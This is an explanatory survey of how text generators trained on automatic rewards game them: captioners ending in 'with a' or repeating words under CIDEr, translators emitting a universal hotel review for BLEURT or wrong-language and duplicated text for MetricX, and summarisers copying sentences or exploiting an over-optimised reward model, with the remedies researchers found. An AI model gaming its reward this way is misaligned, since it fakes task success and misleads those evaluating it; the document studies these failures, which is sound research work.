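Another trick was to write a long caption that repeats the words most likely to be right. A cosine depends only on proportions. If a generator is sure of "dog" and unsure of "frisbee", repeating "dog" makes the doubtful word a smaller share of the caption. CIDEr-D therefore multiplies the similarity by a penalty for any difference in length between caption and reference:

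$$e^{-(l_c - l_s)^2 / 72}$$

The penalty is 0.88 for a difference of three words, 0.61 for six and 0.14 for twelve.

A generator could still avoid the length penalty by repeating safe words only until the caption reaches the right length. CIDEr-D prevents this by clipping n-gram counts, much as BLEU does. It also multiplies the score by 10. Its ranking of sentences had a correlation of 0.94 with the original metric's, so the defences seemed to change the ranking little.

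### Captions that end in "with a"

Rennie and colleagues introduced self-critical training on captioning models, using CIDEr-D as the reward. A generator finishes a text by producing an end mark, a vocabulary item that the scoring program can count as a word or ignore. When the program ignored it, trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains in score, despite CIDEr-D's length penalty and clipping. Counting the end mark as a word removed the problem.

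To see why, suppose a photograph has two references, "a dog on a beach with a ball" and "a dog running on a beach". The table gives CIDEr-D scores for three possible captions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every n-gram has the same rarity weight.

| Caption | End mark ignored | End mark counted |
|---|---|---|
| a dog on a beach | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| a dog on a beach with a | 6.35 | 5.71 |
| a dog on a beach with a stick | 5.90 | 5.36 |

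Adding "with a" to the shortest caption creates eight new n-grams, ranging from "with" to "a beach with a", and all eight occur in the reference that mentions the ball. The caption's similarity to that reference rises by more than its similarity to the other reference falls. Neither clipping nor the length penalty prevents this, because the longer caption repeats no n-gram more often than the reference with the ball does, and it is closer to that reference in length.

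A caption model trained on CIDEr can score higher by ending a caption at "with a" when the object that follows is uncertain. Many captions contain "with a", but the next word depends on the picture, and a wrong noun such as "stick" adds four n-grams that match nothing in the reference captions.

If the end mark counts as a word, the shortest caption gains matches with the reference that also ends in "on a beach". The fragment gains almost nothing, since neither reference ends in "a", so the shortest caption now scores highest. Real rarity weights should widen the gap. People hardly ever end a caption with "with a", so an n-gram containing this ending adds a lot to the fragment's vector without matching anything.

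*Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the same fault in video captions, such as "a woman is talking to a". It attributes this to the models having trouble predicting the end mark, and to word pairs like "to a" being common enough in the references to affect the reward. Adding the end mark to the references substantially reduced the number of incomplete sentences.

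### Bad endings in nearly half of the captions

Two years after the self-critical experiments, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, counted how often such fragments occurred. They trained a plain network and one with attention, which lets the generator focus on different parts of the photograph as it writes. Of the captions that the plain network wrote for 5,000 validation images after self-critical training on CIDEr, 46.44% ended in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". One of them, "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a", scored 146.5. (Papers usually multiply CIDEr by 100. On that scale the invented captions above would score over 500, because they match their references unusually well.)

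| Training | CIDEr | Bad endings | CIDEr after deleting bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, imitation only | 89.8 | 0% | – |
| Plain network, CIDEr reward | 101.8 | 46.4% | 96.1 |
| Plain network, reward and four-word rule | 96.7 | 0% | – |
| With attention, imitation only | 95.1 | 0% | – |
| With attention, CIDEr reward | 105.7 | 43.7% | 100.8 |
| With attention, reward and four-word rule | 102.0 | 0% | – |

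Training on CIDEr raised the plain network's score by 12.0 points, but 5.7 of those points disappeared when the researchers deleted the fragments at the ends of captions. The network with attention gained 10.6 points and lost 4.9 of them in the same test. The fragments therefore accounted for almost half of the apparent improvement in each network. The versions trained by imitation produced no such fragments, so training on CIDEr caused them.

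Guo and colleagues do not say whether their reward counted the end mark. They cite the self-critical paper as their baseline and built on public code for it, but they don't mention its remedy. Their results look like those of a reward that ignored the mark. If the reward did count the mark, the remedy is less reliable than Rennie and colleagues found. So the 46% figure shows how common the fault can become, but it isn't clear evidence against the remedy.

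Guo and colleagues kept the reward unchanged but restricted which words the generator could sample. They listed every four-word sequence that occurs at least five times in the training captions. During training, the generator could choose a word only if it formed a listed sequence with the three words before it. This cut the average number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56. The rule presumably also covers the end mark, so the generator can't stop after "tower with a" if people don't. A later variant replaced the list with a small language model that rules out improbable words. With attention, this variant scored 105.9 without any bad endings, slightly above the version with fragments.

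Ten volunteers compared captions for 200 images from the two attention versions, one with the four-word rule and one with the reward alone. They preferred the caption from the version with the rule 400 times and the other caption 251 times, and rated the two about equal 349 times. The preference is clear but modest if nearly half of the baseline's captions were incomplete. Perhaps the volunteers cared more about whether a caption described the picture correctly than whether it was complete. The researchers had also changed how the generator learns, updating it only on the best of ten sampled captions, so the rule may not explain the whole preference.

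On the public test server for COCO, the standard captioning dataset, 72.7% of the baseline's captions had bad endings, yet it scored 109.3, compared with 104.7 for the version with the four-word rule. The test score still rewards the fragments after the training reward has been fixed, so a team that removes them may fall behind one that keeps them.

Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, report that omitting this token can add up to 4.1 points of CIDEr-D. By comparison, the leading entry on the COCO leaderboard in November 2016 was 1.9 points ahead of the next. The three researchers complain that papers are not transparent about whether they omit the token, so new projects must accept either lower scores or unsatisfactory captions. The problem affects current work because researchers still train on CIDEr, as in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented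 Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024).

### SPIDEr

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, tried SPICE instead of CIDEr because it was a newer metric that had agreed better with human ratings. SPICE largely ignores grammar. It turns each sentence into a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "truck", "red" and "on street", and compares the caption's graph with one built from the references.

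Training on SPICE alone produced long, repetitive captions. For a photograph of a fire truck, the generator wrote a 30-word caption that mentioned a bus four times and a street four times, and ended only because the software capped captions at that length. Repeating a phrase probably lowers the SPICE score very little, because it adds nothing new to the graph SPICE builds from the caption.

Liu and colleagues concluded that a captioning metric must give high scores to captions that people consider good, and that captions with high scores must be good. SPICE meets the first condition but not the second. A metric's agreement with human ratings of existing captions is mostly evidence that it meets the first.

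They therefore added SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights and called the sum SPIDEr. They also trained generators on BLEU, on CIDEr, and on a weighted mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Their method judges each word by completing the caption several times from that point and averaging the scores, which gives more precise credit than one score for the whole sentence. The table gives results on the COCO test server, multiplied by 100.

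| Training | CIDEr-D | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.7 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 53.1 |
| BLEU | 96.6 | 34.6 | 24.9 | 55.0 |
| CIDEr | 99.5 | 33.3 | 24.9 | 54.8 |
| Mixture of four metrics | 101.3 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 55.0 |
| SPIDEr | 100.0 | 32.2 | 25.1 | 54.4 |

Human raters judged captions from the imitation, mixture and SPIDEr versions on 492 test images. Three people rated each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided. For the imitation version, 38% of captions were at least okay. Both reward-trained versions did significantly better, and SPIDEr beat the mixture by four percentage points (p = 0.014), although the mixture had scored higher on all the metrics in the table. All three were far below human captions, 87% of which were at least okay.

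Liu and colleagues attribute SPIDEr's lead to its combination of SPICE, which measures content, and CIDEr, which measures fluency. This is plausible, since CIDEr compares word sequences and would heavily penalize a caption that repeats itself for 30 words. But nobody rated the versions trained on CIDEr or SPICE alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the sum of the two metrics is better than CIDEr by itself. The definitions given to raters also covered only how correctly and specifically a caption describes the image, so a caption with a dangling "with a" could still have passed.

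### When the length penalty causes repetition

COCO captions average 10.5 words and vary little in length. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) trained generators on Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, which average 37.8 words and vary widely in length. Each image has only one reference. The generators trained on CIDEr-D learned to repeat words, writing "aérea aérea aérea" ("aerial" three times) in one description and "casas" ("houses") six times.

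The length penalty explains this. If the reference has 38 words and the caption has 20, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.011. Padding the caption to 38 words removes the penalty. Because of clipping, the extra copies earn no credit, and they also lower the cosine similarity, but even if they halved it, the padded caption would score 45 times as high as the 20-word one. The penalty was meant to prevent repetition in short captions, but it encouraged repetition in long ones. Closing a loophole stops one trick on one kind of data, so researchers have to look for new tricks whenever they change the metric or the data.

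dos Santos and colleagues replaced the penalty with one that depends on the reference's length, so that the 20-word caption would keep 80% of its score, and added a separate penalty for repeated words. Generators trained on this new metric, CIDEr-R, wrote shorter descriptions with less repetition. On COCO, where CIDEr-D had already produced good captions, training on CIDEr-R lowered CIDEr-D from 120.5 to 116.2 and SPICE from 21.1 to 20.3, so the new version may not be the better reward for short captions.

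With much longer references, CIDEr stops being useful even for evaluation. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, tested captioning models on three sets of detailed captions. On the set whose references average 136 words, several models scored zero. On the set with the shortest references, averaging 26 words, a model trained to write detailed captions scored 3.6, while PaliGemma, which wrote only about ten words per image, scored 17.9. Yet GPT-4 rated the detailed captions as more coherent, and a metric that compares objects, attributes and relations also scored them higher.

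## Translation models trained on learned metrics

BLEU gives no credit for synonyms and can rank a false sentence above a true one. An alternative is a learned metric, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. If generators can game BLEU because it only counts matching words, a reward that follows human judgement more closely might be harder to game. Gehrmann (2025) argues in the position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metrics of meaning did reduce gaming significantly, because generators no longer gained from relevant words without fluent context. The translation experiments support this only in part. One system trained on a learned metric translated more than a third of its test sentences into almost the same praise for a hotel, and another wrote in the wrong language more than nine times out of ten.

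### What the metrics take in and put out

A learned metric starts from a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. Its developers add a final layer that outputs a single number, then train the network to predict human ratings. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) describes this process for BLEURT. BLEURT's developers took BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it on synthetic data to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU. They then trained it on human ratings of translations from the WMT workshops of 2017 to 2019.

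| Metric | Starts from | Input |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | BERT | translation, reference |
| COMET | XLM-RoBERTa | source, translation, reference |
| COMETKiwi | InfoXLM | source, translation |
| MetricX-24 | mT5 | source, translation and, if there is one, a reference |

BLEURT and MetricX use different scales. The BLEURT version that Shu and colleagues used has no fixed range, and translations in their sample averaged 0.18. Scores from a later BLEURT version fall mostly between 0 and 1. MetricX follows a scheme in which human annotators deduct points for errors, so as a reward it ranges from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation.

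BLEURT doesn't receive the source sentence, so it can only measure how well a translation agrees with the reference. COMETKiwi compares the translation with the source alone, an approach called quality estimation. MetricX can work with or without a reference. Quality estimation lets developers train a generator on any text in the source language, even if nobody has translated it. But the metric must compare meanings across two languages, and when its input is only the source and the translation, nothing in that input specifies the target language.

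All of these networks learned from ratings of translations that existing systems had produced. Few of those systems would have output a hotel review for every sentence, so the ratings contain little information about how to score such output.

### A BLEURT reward that lowers BLEU

Shu and colleagues wanted to know whether training on BLEURT would change translations in a meaningful way or only teach the generator to exploit the metric. They started from Transformers trained by imitation to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source sentence, the software generated ten candidates by beam search and scored them all with BLEURT. With $s(y^+)$ and $s(y^-)$ for the generator's own scores for the best and worst candidates, and $m$ for a margin, training minimised

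$$\max\big(0,\; m - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\big)$$

This trains the generator to favour the better of the two candidates by at least the margin. The rule makes high-reward outputs more probable, as a policy gradient would, although it isn't one. The researchers also trained versions on a sentence-level form of BLEU.

| | German | Romanian | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU before | 30.21 | 34.11 | 34.20 | 28.81 |
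| BLEU after training on BLEU | 30.98 | 34.47 | 35.11 | 28.92 |
| BLEU after training on BLEURT | 28.94 | 34.17 | 33.07 | 20.75 |
| BLEURT before | 0.167 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.154 |
| BLEURT after training on BLEURT | 0.195 | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score in all four languages and lowered BLEU in three of them, with the largest drop in Japanese. Shu and colleagues report the BLEURT gains as percentages, such as 31% for Japanese, but these percentages mean little because BLEURT has no natural zero. The Japanese gain was 0.048, a tenth of the standard deviation of BLEURT scores in their sample.

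BLEU falls whether a generator moves towards faithful paraphrases or towards nonsense, so the loss of eight BLEU points doesn't by itself show whether gaming occurred. For one Russian sentence, the reference translation mentions "recent" scientific achievements. The original system wrote "modern" breakthroughs and the BLEURT-trained one wrote "the latest" breakthroughs. "Latest" is closer in meaning to "recent", but BLEU gives credit for neither word.

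Human ratings can separate the two cases. Three crowd workers compared each pair of translations for adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether any meaning is missing). The translations were of 50 sentences each from German, Russian and Japanese. The table shows how often a majority preferred each system. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
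|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against original | 24% to 22% | 21% to 21% | 23% to 17% |
| BLEU-trained against original | 26% to 16% | 21% to 17% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27% to 23% | 23% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that the BLEURT reward improved adequacy and coverage, with no significant gain in fluency. The evidence for an improvement is weak. The lead in coverage is about nine sentences out of 150, which could be chance, and the BLEU-trained systems had a larger lead over the original in adequacy. But the results show no sign of a collapse. For Japanese, where BLEU had fallen furthest, the workers were almost evenly divided on all three questions. Most of them probably couldn't read the source and judged the translations against the reference, so they may have missed some errors in the scientific texts.

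The researchers also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They noticed that BLEURT sometimes gave very different scores to two sentences that differed only in a rare surname.

### A hotel review for every sentence

Two years later Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found the kind of gaming that Shu and colleagues had looked for. They trained Transformers by imitation to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, then continued with minimum risk training, the method that had given Kiegeland and Kreutzer their largest BLEU gains. They repeated this second stage with different metrics as the reward and recorded how the other metrics' scores changed. The table gives the changes for English to German at the point where the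 reward was highest. UniTE is another learned metric, used here with the reference translation but not the source text.

| Reward | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |

A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative. With BLEURT as the reward, BLEU dropped to zero, and COMET and UniTE collapsed too. Very free paraphrasing could explain the drop in BLEU, but probably not the drops in COMET and UniTE, which were trained on human ratings and don't depend on exact wording.

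For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system wrote the same two German sentences. They praise a hotel's location and staff in broken grammar and twice contain the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). For another 386, it wrote the same text with one letter capitalised. Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because BLEURT gives it a high score whatever the reference is. The text scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

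The text came from the English–German training data, which contains many hotel reviews with sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable", so the imitation stage had already made such phrases easy for the generator to produce. Minimum risk training considered twelve candidate translations per source sentence, and once some hotel phrases appeared among them and scored well, it made those phrases more probable. Because a universal translation is rewarded for every source sentence rather than just one, the updates from the whole dataset probably reinforced each other. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's weakness has a related origin, because its training data also came from translation collections and included a large amount of synthetic text.

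The universal translation took time to appear. For English to German, BLEURT peaked after 5,750 training steps when it was the reward, while COMET peaked after 550 when it was the reward. Early in the BLEURT run, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE all rose while BLEU fell, much as BLEURT and BLEU had moved in the 2021 experiment. In translation into English, BLEURT peaked after at most 550 steps and the other learned metrics rose with it. Shu and colleagues had tested only translation into English, so their more favourable result doesn't conflict with this one.

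Yan and colleagues tried two remedies for English-to-German translation. The first was a training objective that combined the reward with imitation. When the reward had 40% or 60% of the weight, the collapse disappeared, BLEU stayed stable and the learned metrics still improved. The second was to combine BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning but is not trained on human ratings, so that a bad translation would have to be overrated by both metrics to earn a high reward.

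To check for universal translations, Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the output, which is highest when every test sentence gets a different translation. For 3,003 sentences the maximum is $\log_2 3003 = 11.55$. The BLEURT-trained system had an entropy of 6.58, equivalent to producing only $2^{6.58}$, or about 96, different texts equally often. Both combinations brought the entropy back to 11.55, which shows that the system had stopped repeating itself but not that its translations were good. The study has no human ratings, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a fault shared by all the metrics they compared.

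### Quality estimation as the reward

Many languages have few translations to serve as references. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) set out to improve language models that translate among 101 languages, using only untranslated text. They trained the models using GRPO with a reward based on MetricX, and found several kinds of bad translation that score well on MetricX.

One test task was to translate into Chinese a sentence about USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee making the sport safe for athletes. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase, and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training without worrying about safety. In another English–Chinese example, an English paraphrase scored −0.66. According to Liu and colleagues, an exact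 copy of the source gets a perfect score, and training on such a reward can lead a model to repeat its input.

A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters exploited the metric differently, by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also use a reference translation, which it receives in the same string as the source and the translation being scored. Liu and colleagues believe that the metric treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. Larger models did not do this.

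The WALAR method adds two checks to the reward. In the first, a program identifies the language of the output, and a translation in the wrong language gets −25 regardless of its MetricX score.

The second check looks for omissions and additions. A multilingual network represents each word of the source and the translation as a vector, and the software pairs words whose vectors are similar in context. The software then computes an F-score as in ROUGE, with these pairs in place of identical words. With $a$ for the number of pairs, $m$ for the length of the source and $n$ for the length of the translation:

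$$F = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

The reward for a translation in the right language is its MetricX score plus $20F$. If an eight-word source has an eight-word translation and every word has one partner, $F$ is 1 and the $20F$ term adds 20 points. If the generator then appends six invented words without partners, $F$ falls to 16/22 and the term adds 14.5 points, a loss of 5.5. By comparison, MetricX deducted at most 2.05 points for the invented clause in the gymnastics example.

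The word check created a new loophole. Words copied from the source align very well with themselves, so training on the check could produce translations that mix languages. WALAR therefore uses a second program to remove passages in the wrong language from the translation before the software counts the pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The table uses a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, which suits comparison across many languages. It also uses XCOMET, a successor to COMET, and the researchers gave output in the wrong language the lowest possible XCOMET score. Both scores are averages for translation out of seven languages.

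| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check removed the worst failure, but BLEU was still lower than before training. Adding the word check raised BLEU by nearly six points and brought the output length close to the references'. The output was already too long before training, so the metric did not cause all of the excess. XCOMET was slightly higher without the word check, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed the remaining problem.

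Two evaluations that were not part of the reward support the full method. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, rated translations from 0 to 100 using reference translations, and LLaMAX3's average rose from 57.3 to 67.0. Native speakers also compared translations from before and after training without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24% from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and in 51% and 10% from English to Kannada. They did not rate the versions with only one check or none, so the evidence for each individual check comes only from automatic scores. Two other models gained less, with BLEU rising from 13.8 to 14.3 for one and from 16.0 to 17.0 for the other.

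### Mixed rewards and updated rewards

Where references exist, a generator can train on BLEU and a learned metric together. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared three rewards for translation between English and Chinese: BLEU, COMETKiwi, and their sum. They used GRPO without a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models that had no prior chat training. The model writes out its reasoning and then the translation, and an output in the wrong format gets a fixed penalty. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

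| Reward | BLEU, to Chinese | COMETKiwi, to Chinese | XCOMET, to Chinese | BLEU, to English | COMETKiwi, to English | XCOMET, to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 |
| Sum of both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

Training on BLEU or COMETKiwi alone improved that metric but could push the other below its starting value. Training on their sum achieved most of the COMETKiwi gain and slightly higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone. The two metrics have different faults, so a trick that exploits one will often fail on the other, as it did when Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with a second metric.

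Feng and colleagues describe the BLEU-trained translations as literal and the COMETKiwi-trained ones as faithful in meaning but worded differently from the reference. That may be right, but they have no human ratings to confirm it. COMETKiwi's reliability also varies with translation direction. In a test by Gehrmann on pairs of translations of similar quality, an older, smaller version of COMETKiwi gave the higher score to the translation people had rated higher in 86% of cases for English to Chinese, but in only 59% for Chinese to English, compared with 50% for random guessing.

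Another approach is to retrain the metric whenever the generator changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *RIVAL* to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. Without using human ratings, they trained a reward model to score GPT-4o's translations above those of the generator they wanted to improve, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The reward model ranked 99.5% of the pairs correctly. When they kept it fixed while training the generator, the reward kept rising, but the generator began to add content that was not in the source. GPT-4o's own ratings of the output improved at first and then declined.

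The reward model had been trained on the generator's original translations but not its later ones, so after each round of generator training, Li and colleagues collected the new translations and retrained the reward model to distinguish them from GPT-4o's.

| Subtitles, Chinese to English | Mean mark from GPT-4o | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.9 |
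| First round | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| Second round, updated reward model | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| Third round, updated again | 3.53 | 66.5 |

The first update to the reward helped considerably, but in the third round GPT-4o's scores fell while COMETKiwi's rose slightly, so updating the reward doesn't guarantee steady progress. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the generator was learning to match, which makes it a questionable judge of the result.

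Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the very large number of possible translations, which a reward based only on preferences can't constrain enough. In experiments with news and other written text, they therefore trained the reward model to predict BLEU as well. Over three rounds, English-to-Chinese BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and COMETKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. Without the BLEU prediction, COMETKiwi rose similarly, but BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1.

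### Testing on the metric used in training

Feng and colleagues used COMETKiwi both as a reward and as one of their three test metrics. Pombal and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of that work, when a system uses a metric to guide its choice of translation, evaluating the output with the same metric or a related one can severely distort the scores of individual translations and make them agree less well with human judgements.

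A simple model shows why a related metric is not a safe substitute. Suppose that a metric's score is the true quality of a translation plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and have equal variance. Choosing translations by their score then raises both equally, so if the average score rises by 4 points, quality rises by only 2. If a second metric has errors of the same size that have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, its average score will rise by 3 points. This would appear to confirm most of the gain, although a third of the rise is shared error.

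Learned metrics are often related. Yan and colleagues found particularly strong correlations between metrics that start from the same language model, such as COMET and UniTE. XCOMET, the other learned test metric in *MT-R1-Zero*, belongs to the same family as COMETKiwi. For English to Chinese, the paper's 7-billion-parameter model trained on COMETKiwi beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model from Anthropic, by 1.7 points on COMETKiwi and 1.1 points on XCOMET, but scored 15.6 points lower on BLEU. These scores can't establish whether its translations are better than Claude's.

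Liu and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose the weight of the word check in WALAR. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased BLEU on the development data from 12.9 to 19.7 but lowered MetricX from −4.4 to −5.3 and XCOMET from 73.6 to 72.5. They relied on BLEU, partly because training on a learned metric could have inflated the other two scores. If they had relied on MetricX, they would have left the word check out.

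## Summarisation models trained on human preferences

Learned translation metrics are trained on ratings of earlier systems' outputs. To match readers' preferences more closely, developers can also ask people to choose between the generator's own outputs and train a reward model on those choices. OpenAI did this for summaries in two projects, published in 2019 and 2020. In both, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from models trained by imitation and to the human-written references. But the first project's models mostly copied sentences from the source text, and in the second, stronger optimisation produced garbled summaries that the reward model rated highly.

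### Summarisers that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, where users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). For each text, hired labellers picked the best of four summaries. The reward model learned to score the chosen summary highest, and a KL penalty kept the generator close to the original GPT-2. As the generator changed, the researchers collected labels on its new output and retrained the reward model, using up to 60,000 labels for each dataset.

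| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to imitation-trained model | 97% | 80% |
| Preferred to human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole | 71% | 98% |
| Average ROUGE (imitation-trained model) | 11.2 (11.9) | 28.7 (31.1) |
| Accurate summaries out of 30 (imitation-trained model) | 26 (8) | 29 (19) |

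Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models copied selectively. The network had no special mechanism for copying. Of the summaries of Reddit posts, 28% began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before reinforcement learning, so this skill may not have come from the reward.

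The researchers found the 96% preference over human references worrying and offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true, whereas the imitation-trained model paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The second is that labellers could work fast by mainly checking for copying, since it takes very little time to see whether a sentence occurs in the article. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement of the work, says that the labellers preferred sentences copied wholesale, so the models learned to copy.

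Agreement rates support the suspicion that the labellers and the researchers wanted different things. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers picked the same one 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The reward model seems to have predicted the labellers' choices well enough, so the problem was mainly the choices themselves. Labellers from the same company also did the final evaluation, so it wasn't a held-out check and was unlikely to expose a preference they had supplied. ROUGE was held out, and the preference-trained model did score lower on it than the imitation-trained model, but ROUGE also falls when a summary is well paraphrased. The problem became clear when the researchers counted copied sentences.

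The researchers also tried preference training on a generator that had first been trained on reference summaries. It copied 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. So although copying was a poor way to summarise, it did have one real advantage, accuracy.

### Closer work with the labellers

Much of the same team tried again the following year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), using larger models and putting more effort into the labels. They kept only Reddit posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would vary less. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Labellers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, which brought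 out ambiguities. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale.

The team collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. On one subset, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Choosing between two summaries at random would give 50% agreement, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, but the gap between labellers and researchers had closed.

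The researchers built the reward model from a summariser trained by imitation, adding a new output layer to produce the score. They shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. They then trained the generator using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.05$.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter generator's summaries to the references in 61% of cases, and those of an imitation-trained model ten times as large in 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter generator, the figure was about 70%. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the references.

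### How much of the preference was for length

The preference-trained generators also wrote longer summaries, usually near the upper end of the allowed range. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It has one term for each generator and one for the ratio of the two lengths. With $P$ for the probability that people prefer a summary from generator A to one from B, $s$ for a generator's strength and $\ell$ for length, the model amounts to

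$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = s_A - s_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the remaining terms give the estimated preference between summaries of the same length. For the 6.7-billion-parameter generator, controlling for length lowered the preference over reference summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of the generator's lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

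Most of the preference therefore remains after the correction. The correction may remove too much, because longer summaries can cover more of the post, and coverage was the aspect of quality that improved most in these generators. However, the regression uses a single length effect for all generators, and length may affect preference more for some generators than for others.

The reward model had its own bias towards longer summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared the two versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time (63% in the paper's main text). When the edit made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%. A generator trained with this reward model would learn too little about the value of shortening a summary.

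### Loosening the KL penalty

The 2019 project had already shown what can happen without a KL penalty. In a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, the generator wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A programming error later showed the limits of the penalty, which can keep text fluent even when the reward is badly wrong. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still favoured natural language, so the generator learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which the labellers had been told to rate very low.

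To find out how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of generators on an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties. The table shows how far three of these generators moved, measured as KL divergence in nats (natural-logarithm units). The last column is this distance multiplied by $\beta$.

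| Penalty strength $\beta$ | KL divergence from the starting model | Average charge on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |

The reward model predicted what share of each generator's summaries people would prefer to the reference, and the researchers compared this prediction with the share that labellers actually preferred.

With light optimisation, predicted and actual human preference both rose. As the penalty weakened, predicted preference kept rising, while actual preference lagged and then fell. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

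Like the learned translation metrics, the reward model was trained mostly on ordinary text, so it scored some very unusual summaries much too highly.

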